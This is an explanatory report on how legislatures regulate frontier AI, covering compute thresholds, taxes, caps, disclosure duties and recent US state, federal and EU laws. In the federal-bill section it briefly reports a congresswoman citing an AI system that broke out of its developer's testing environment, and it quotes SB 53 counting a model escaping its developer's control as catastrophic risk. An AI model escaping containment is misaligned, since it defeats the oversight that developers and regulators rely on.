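# Thresholds, standards, caps and taxes for frontier AI: how legislatures choose and what lasts

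## The instruments and the terms

Frontier AI regulation is the law on the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, called frontier models, and on the companies that train them, called frontier developers. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, and other companies build it into their own products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples for March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Few companies can afford to train frontier models. A legislature that wants to make frontier developers more careful has several legal instruments, and economists and legislators tend to prefer different ones.

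### A cost that falls on others

In an example with invented numbers, a developer must decide when to release a new frontier model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, perhaps because criminals use it to shut down hospital networks. The expected harm is $500 million. Three more months of testing would halve the chance of disaster and cost the developer $50 million in wages, computing and lost sales. Society would gain from the delay, because expected harm would fall by $250 million. But the developer would pay the whole $50 million, and nearly all of the benefit would go to patients and hospitals that had no part in the decision, so a developer that considers only its own finances would release the model immediately.

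Economists call such a cost an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to an activity and that its price therefore leaves out. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies the idea to frontier AI and argues that without regulation, market incentives will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about catastrophic risk, meaning severe and irreversible damage from misuse of a model or loss of control over it. Developers keep the gains from a more capable model but leave the cost of that risk out of their decisions about release and scale. A developer would bear some of the harm, since a disaster would ruin its reputation and perhaps end the company, but those losses are small beside $500 billion.

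### Training compute and what it costs

Laws on frontier AI mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to define which models they cover. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data defines as a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures how fast a chip computes.

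Two compute thresholds recur in the law. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which a later president rescinded, used 10^26 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR calculates that a current smartphone would take 100,000 years to perform 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, find that an Nvidia A100, a chip built for data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10^25 would therefore occupy roughly 1,000 of these chips for a year, and a run of 10^26 roughly 10,000. Real training needs more chips or more time, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

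The cost in dollars depends on assumptions about chip prices and that waiting time. Heim and Koessler assume a newer chip rented at $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a cost of $1 per 10^18 operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour (15 to 35 per cent of its rated speed in the main phase of training) and multiply by an hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00. These assumptions give the following costs for the two thresholds.

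| Assumptions from | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | $7 million | $70 million |
| *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* | $10 million | $100 million |
| Denain and Wu | $12–56 million | $120–560 million |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of a 10^25 run at "tens of millions of Euros", in line with the upper part of this range. A well-funded start-up can therefore afford a run at the lower threshold, while a run at the higher one is a large investment even for a big company. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with an estimate above 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, cost $490 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman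 and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

The figures in the table leave out staff and, more importantly, the experiments that come before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs for released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. A law that counts the operations used to train one finished model therefore measures a small part of the developer's computing.

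### What each instrument would make the developer do

A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, charges the developer an amount equal to the harm that one more unit of its activity does to others. In the example, the tax would be $500 million on an immediate release and $250 million on a release after testing. The developer can save $250 million in tax by spending $50 million on tests, so it tests without an official ordering it to.

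In practice, a tax needs a base that officials can measure, and expected harm is hard to measure. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity use at data centres, carbon emissions and the FLOP each company uses as possible bases. It also discusses Korinek and Lockwood's proposal for a token tax, which would apply to the units of text or data that an AI model processes or sells. These bases are only loosely related to catastrophic risk. A tax on compute encourages a developer to train a smaller model, but not to spend three months testing the model it already has, unless the rate is lower for tested models.

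Under a standard, the developer must behave in a certain way or reach a certain result. It might have to test for three months, pass an outside audit or protect the finished model against theft. Here the developer spends the $50 million because the law requires it. It then owes nothing for the remaining $250 million of expected harm, which it would still have to pay for under the tax.

A disclosure duty is a standard that requires the developer to inform others. The developer might have to publish its safety plan, give its test results to a regulator or report accidents. Bommasani and colleagues list the parts of a duty to report accidents: which events count, what information to give, who must report and who receives the report. Disclosure works through other people, such as customers who go elsewhere, investors who ask questions or officials who learn enough to act. It does not by itself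 delay the release in the example. Bommasani and colleagues expect that disclosure, together with outside verification, would lead companies to compete on safety, but they accept that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or redress for the injured.

A cap, or quota, is a legal limit on a quantity. It might bar a developer from training any model above 10^26 FLOP, or it might limit the compute the developer can use each year for all its research. Given Denain and Wu's figures, these limits are very different, because the yearly one would also cover experiments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a hardware version, in which physical limits on the connections between chips prevent anyone from joining too many of them together.

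Tradable permits divide a cap into shares that companies can buy and sell. The government fixes the total, say 10^27 FLOP of training a year for the whole industry, and issues permits that add up to it. Our developer must hold enough permits to cover its training run. If it needs more, it can buy them from a company that values them less, and if it finds a way to train with less compute, it can sell the permits it doesn't need.

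Liability applies after the harm. The developer may do as it likes, but it must compensate the victims if the disaster happens. When the developer can pay in full, liability has the same effect as the tax, since a one in 1,000 chance of paying $500 billion is an expected loss of $500 million. But if the whole company is worth $60 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $60 million. Testing would cut this by $30 million but cost $50 million, so the developer does not test. *From Principles to Rules* warns that the costs of frontier AI may exceed what developers could ever pay in compensation.

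### The trigger and the obligation

Every law on frontier AI sets a trigger, which determines who is covered, and an obligation, which determines what they must do. Public debate often fails to distinguish these two choices.

The usual trigger is a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value, such as 10^26 FLOP, and gives more scrutiny to anything above it. Heim and Koessler divide the policymaker's task into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the rule begins, and what to require above that value, which the first four decisions do not settle.

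Laws with the same threshold can have different consequences for a developer, from an audit to a ban. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and our developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26. One law might require an independent audit before the developer releases the model. Another might charge $1 for every 10^18 operations above the threshold. That would come to $100 million and raise the cost of the run by half, at the prices in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*. A third might ban the run or require a licence for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something close to a licence, under which only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially dangerous frontier systems.

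Crossing a compute threshold is legal but gives a developer new duties, whereas exceeding a compute cap is illegal. The two are easy to confuse because both may use the number 10^26.

The same obligation can also have different triggers. An audit duty could apply to companies above a certain revenue, to models with a certain number of users or to models that score highly on a test of hacking skill. Bommasani and colleagues mention precedents from other fields of law, including the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which uses a threshold of $500,000 in yearly business revenue, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A trigger may also leave room for judgement. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on factors such as its capabilities or its number of users, even if its training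 compute is below 10^25.

Compute became the common trigger largely for practical reasons. Sastry and colleagues observe that large-scale computing is easy to detect and measure, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but not the model's capabilities. They also note that compute is linked to risk through a chain of imperfect correlations, from compute to performance in training, from that performance to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk. They therefore want compute thresholds to be an "initial filter" that leads mainly to notification and closer study, with more demanding requirements imposed only on better evidence about the particular model.

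Critics of such laws who say that a small, cheap model could be dangerous and escape the rules are objecting to the trigger. Moving the threshold would not answer critics who say that audits find little, because their objection is to the obligation.

### Efficiency

Efficiency here means achieving a given reduction in harm at the least total cost, and the case for taxes rests largely on it. Suppose that removing one unit of expected harm is worth $5 million to the public. One developer could remove four units, at a cost of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $6 million. Another could remove two, at $4 million and $9 million. A uniform standard that makes each developer remove two units costs the first $3 million and the second $13 million, or $16 million in all. A tax of $5 million per unit leads each developer to remove every unit that costs less than the tax. The first removes three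 and the second removes one, so the same four units are removed for $10 million.

Tradable permits would lead to the same division of the work, because the second developer would rather buy permits than spend $9 million on its second unit. With either a tax or permits, the government does not need to know which developer can improve more cheaply. Tax payments are a cost to the companies, but this calculation leaves them out because they move money to the treasury without using anything up.

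The example assumes that someone can measure expected harm, but nobody can yet do this reliably for catastrophic AI risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that Pigouvian taxes fall short of the best outcome because people hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot see what developers expect. They propose first choosing between immediate release and a controlled trial, then, after any trial, deciding whether to release the model or withdraw it. A tax is therefore cheapest only under certain conditions, which AI may or may not meet.

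### Terms for the politics

Even an efficient instrument needs the consent of every veto player, meaning each person or body whose agreement is required to change the law. For a US federal statute these are normally the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds of both houses can override the president. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if the veto players do not agree on a change. Before a country has any AI law, the status quo is that our developer may release its model when it likes. Once a law is enacted, it becomes the status quo, and a chamber that could have blocked it can now block its repeal.

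Repealability is how readily the veto players would agree to remove a policy once circumstances change. It depends on how many veto players there are and what each would gain or lose if the policy were removed. An executive order is an extreme case, since a president can withdraw an order signed by a predecessor.

Durability is how long a policy stays in force and keeps its intended effect. A law can stay in force but lose its intended effect through drift, which happens when changes in the world alter what the law does while its text stays the same. For example, if a law covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and such training runs become cheap, the law will cover many developers its drafters did not have in mind.

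In theory, a tax on harm would, under the right conditions, make our developer and its rivals safer for less money than a uniform standard would. Why do legislatures so often choose other instruments, and does the choice affect how long a rule lasts?

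## What frontier AI laws have chosen so far

Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, enacted laws on frontier models. In July 2026 six members of Congress introduced a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). All five measures use training compute to determine which models they cover, and the American ones also use company size. The measures require developers to write safety plans, disclose information, report accidents and, in some cases, pay for audits. None of them taxes a model's risk or caps the compute developers may use.

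| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also need yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
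| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
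| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Framework, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced 23 July 2026, not enacted by mid-November |

The last recorded changes to these figures came in 2026. New York amended its law in March, and the federal sponsors rewrote their financial tests between June and July. As of November 2026, there is no record that either compute figure has changed.

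### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The American threshold dates from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Developers of such models had to report their training plans, how they protected the models against theft, and the results of their safety tests.

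The order set the number as a stopgap for a reporting duty and did not explain how it was derived. It was higher than the training compute of any model then known. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26. California's legislators still used the threshold to define which models their frontier regulation covers, and even copied the phrase about integers. New York, Illinois and the federal sponsors followed them.

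The European threshold came a few weeks after the American one. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added the figure of 10^25 in the final talks, which ended in December 2023. The Commission explained at the time that this threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It therefore applied to models already on the market, while the American threshold would have given the government notice of models that nobody had yet trained.

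The two thresholds also have different legal effects. A developer whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Under the American texts, any general-purpose model above 10^26 is a frontier model, and the developer cannot argue for an exception.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models with state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so the cost test would have exempted runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^26, but at Denain and Wu's prices, every run above 10^26 would have met the cost test.

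Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The fine for a violation that caused harm could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations.

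Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model's use involved a high-risk setting, critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about AI systems and could keep pace with them.

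These are largely objections to the trigger. Yet exactly a year later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also by Wiener, which has the same compute threshold and likewise ignores how people use a model. The obligations had changed far more. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the new law is narrower than earlier proposals with a "kill switch" and third-party audits. The new law also dropped the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. The strictness of the duties therefore probably mattered more than the veto message suggests. Legislators did concede part of the governor's point in the law's findings, where they accept that small models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

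### California's law and its successors

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

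Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. With each new model, a frontier developer must publish a short report that includes the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

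A large frontier developer, defined as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

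The company writes its own framework and must keep the promises in it for as long as they remain in the document. One developer might promise to withhold any model that scores above 20 per cent on a test of bioweapons knowledge, while another might set the threshold at 60 per cent, and both would comply with the law. Either could later change its threshold, provided that it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. According to the California Legislature, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, although some gave too little information.

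The fines are small by the industry's standards. Suppose the developer in the earlier example promised three months of tests in its framework, then skipped them and saved $50 million. California could fine it at most $1 million for that violation. The federal bill would allow a fine of up to $90 million if a court found that the violation had lasted 90 days. In the EU, a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for breaking its duties under the AI Act. California's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under that clause.

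New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047 than the final law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the original bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, and it barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

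The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators replaced the compute-based test for a large developer with a revenue threshold of $500 million. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not contain the ban on deployment.

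New York kept some stricter terms. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has registered, named its principal owners and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new statute.

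Illinois requires independent audits, which California considered but dropped. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an early version of California's bill would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before they passed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. In most other respects, the law follows the definitions and thresholds of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the annual review as a compliance audit. Such an audit can show that a developer broke its commitments, but may not show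 whether those commitments were too weak.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft covered much besides frontier models, including research programmes and AI education. They later split it up, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the main terms of the June version, several of which had changed by July.

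| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Company that must have a framework | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Yearly audit; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |
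| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, with up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| Expiry | After three years unless Congress renews the rules | None |

The federal bill's new financial test covers different companies from California's revenue test. A start-up that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, has annual revenue of $40 million and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development in three years would be too small for California's main duties but would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. A retailer with annual revenue of $2 billion that has spent $300 million on one such model would have California's main duties but would not be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. Revenue indicates what a company can afford, while development spending shows more directly how much frontier work it does.

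The very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would check whether a company has followed its framework, as an auditor does, and would also judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

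The bill's test is weaker than it may appear because it compares only a model's total benefits with its total expected harm. Our developer's model carries an expected harm of $500 million. If its benefits were worth $2 billion, it would pass without further testing, even though three more months of tests would cost $50 million and prevent $250 million of expected harm. An efficient rule would require those tests, because it compares the cost of each further precaution with the harm it prevents.

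A bad report would not by itself stop a release. The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations and publish a redacted version of the report, or face fines. But the bill sets no separate fine for failing to fix a weakness, unless the department's regulations require the fix.

If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, however, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable only with a new finding each time. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge a final order in court. Anyone who wilfully defied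 an order could face up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could use a different power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Broadband Breakfast's account of the June draft mentions no emergency orders. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, one of them, Representative Erin Houchin, referred to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes her saying that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill's reporting rules would cover more of these incidents than California's do. California counts the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.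 The federal definition omits that condition for both.

The bill would also displace state laws on the same subjects, which is a source of much of the opposition to federal legislation. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one does not pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

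### Why compute became the trigger

Heim and Koessler, along with Sastry and colleagues, made the fullest early case for compute thresholds in 2024, after the two numbers had appeared but before any American state had enacted a frontier law. Their case rests on when a regulator can know a model's training compute, who can check that figure and how few companies a threshold affects.

A developer can estimate compute before training begins. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the units of text it learns from). A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so its developer knows before training that it will cross the American threshold. The developer can test for dangerous skills only once the model exists, and can count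 users only after release.

The estimate has become less certain since laws began to count later training. All the American texts include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of improving an existing model, in the total. A model that finishes its initial training at 0.9 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier model if the developer spends another 0.2 × 10^26 on improving it.

Outsiders can check how much computing a developer used because chips are physical objects. For example, a company with only 1,000 Nvidia A100s could not have trained a model with 10^26 operations within a year, because that would take about ten times as many chips. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows how many it used and for how long. Sastry and colleagues add that very few companies make advanced chips, which helps governments track where the chips go. Legislators have made little use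 of this so far. Neither the California nor the New York law provides for inspections of a developer's computing records, and both rely first on the developer's own count.

Training with that much compute is expensive, so most companies fall below the threshold. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal bill, praised it for covering only a handful of companies. The revenue tests narrow the group further. Revenue isn't directly connected to danger, since a poor company can train a dangerous model, but the tests keep the most expensive duties off companies that might struggle to pay for them.

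SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. The California Legislature thus favours definitions with much the same practical merits that Heim and Koessler found in compute.

Compute still doesn't measure risk, so Heim and Koessler wanted it to serve only as a first filter. California comes close to this for smaller frontier developers, which only have to publish basic facts, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk. The EU requires more of developers whose models reach its threshold. They must reduce systemic risks unless they can persuade the Commission that their model has none.

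The federal bill departs further from their advice. Its text sets obligations mostly by compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena writes that it would set them according to what a system can do. A developer moves into a higher tier when it spends more, regardless of what its models can do. A model's abilities matter mainly for the verifier's judgement and the emergency orders.

### Few limits on risk, and no price

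The enacted laws mostly regulate what a developer must write down, publish, report and let others inspect. A performance limit would instead require the model itself to meet a certain level of safety. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both contained such a limit, a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's legislators removed the ban from the RAISE Act before it took effect.

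Europe's AI Act is the nearest equivalent in force. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks but sets no numerical level. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing. The federal emergency order would be stronger, but the Secretary could use it only against an imminent catastrophe.

Private liability plays little part in these laws. In California only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. Victims would have to rely on general negligence or product liability law, which the state laws leave in place.

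Developers pay money under some of these measures, but the payments are not a Pigouvian tax. A company owes a fine only when it breaks a rule, so one that complies may still impose a large expected harm on others without paying for it. New York divides the cost of its new office among the large frontier developers, and the federal bill would charge them a fee to cover the cost of registration. Those amounts depend on the regulator's expenses, so a developer that halved its model's chance of causing a disaster would owe the same fee.

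## Taxes and caps proposed for AI

Several members of Congress proposed taxes on AI in 2026 to fund jobs and public services or to give the public part ownership of the industry. None of these taxes would rise with the danger of a developer's models. Proposals to reduce catastrophic risk would instead limit how developers use their compute, and no legislature has enacted them.

### What the tax proposals would charge for

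| Proposal | What it would tax | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| House bill by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee | Tokens at 2% of their value or AI revenue at 3%, whichever raises more | Jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal | Energy that data centres use | Health care, jobs and education |
| Senator Ron Wyden's discussion draft | Gross receipts from data-centre services | Make data centres pay for disruption to communities; help displaced workers |
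| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company's stock | Public ownership and yearly payments to everyone in the country |

The House bill would create an excise tax, a tax on a particular product or activity. The rates of 2 and 3 per cent would apply while unemployment was 5 per cent or lower, and would rise if unemployment went higher (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). At the initial rates, a company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million. It would owe more under the token test only if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion. The developer in the running example could not lower its rate by testing its model for three more months, because the rate would depend on national unemployment.

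Warren would tax data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). A developer could reduce this tax by using more efficient chips, which would save electricity without making its models safer.

Wyden's draft would tax data centres' receipts and withdraw several of their tax breaks, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of new equipment sooner. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that Congress is more likely to withdraw tax breaks than to pass the tax on receipts, because members of both parties have introduced bills to withdraw them. It cites an estimate that ending bonus depreciation for AI data centres would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Republican senator Bernie Moreno would go further, imposing a 100 per cent tax on the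 state and local incentives that large AI data centres receive.

Sanders's bill would apply to AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, so an investor who had owned 10 per cent of it would own 5 per cent. The government would pay out 5 per cent of the stock's average value each year. Sanders expects the stock to be worth $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 a year for each US resident. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, an article hostile to the bill, wrongly presents this as a monthly sum.

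The Sanders bill might still affect safety, because the government would get seats on each company's board. Its representatives could vote only for certain public interests, including worker welfare and public safety, even against the company's financial interests. They might insist on our developer's three months of tests. But this influence would come from owning the shares, while the tax itself would take half of each company's stock regardless of how careful the company was.

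Many other taxes are possible. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. They include a water fee for data centres, a robotaxi tax and a surcharge on employers that displace workers. They are meant to raise revenue, make companies pay a fair share, cover the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. None of the 34 is a tax on catastrophic risk. Ramzanali also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, which helps explain why so many proposals tax receipts, tokens, energy or stock instead.

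### Designs that come closer to a price on risk

Researchers have suggested a few taxes that might affect catastrophic risk, but only in outline. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* considers addressing the risks of very large models with excess-profit taxes, which apply to profits above an ordinary level. It acknowledges that such a tax does not rise with each additional unit of harm, so making a model safer would not lower the developer's tax bill.

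The paper also suggests lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on public safety benchmarks. Suppose our developer owed $100 million on a training run, but only $40 million if its model passed a set of safety tests. It would spend $50 million to pass them because it would save $60 million in tax. But companies may learn to pass the tests while the underlying risk hardly changes, so officials would have to keep replacing the tests.

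*AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions a refundable deposit. A developer would pay the government when it released a model and get the money back with interest if the model caused no safety problem within a set period. The deposit would do little to prevent rare disasters. If a developer deposited $1 billion and had a one in 1,000 chance of losing it, its expected loss would be $1 million, far too little to justify $50 million of tests. A deposit would work better against common accidents. If the developer had a one in five chance of losing the same sum, halving that chance would save it $100 million in expected losses.

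### The charge on chips sold to China

The US president has already imposed a charge on some AI chips without a new act of Congress. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed with President Trump in August 2025 to pay 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. In December he announced a 25 per cent rate for Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 he issued a proclamation that turned the charge into a 25 per cent import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

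Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China must first enter the United States for testing by an independent laboratory, and they incur the tariff on arrival. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and HotHardware expects an import tariff to face less legal scrutiny than the earlier revenue deal.

At a price of about $27,000 for an H200, the tariff comes to $6,750. The rate is the same for a buyer that trains frontier models and one that runs a shopping site. Other parts of the policy deal with security. Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, states that China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers buy, and that Chinese buyers must have adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes. The policy therefore combines a tariff with a cap, but it is looser than the earlier controls, which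 barred the H200 from China.

The tariff has applied to few chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August a limited number reached the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, as James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). China's government decides on each import, and most of the chips the United States has licensed for the two companies must stay outside the mainland. Because Chinese officials are holding back imports, these sales show little about how buyers respond to the 25 per cent charge.

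### AI capital and AI consumption

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish taxes on AI capital, such as chips, data centres and robots, from taxes on AI consumption, meaning the AI services people buy for their own use. A consumption tax would apply to a student who pays for a chatbot, but not to a hospital that uses the same model to read scans. A capital tax would raise the cost of both services, because both need chips.

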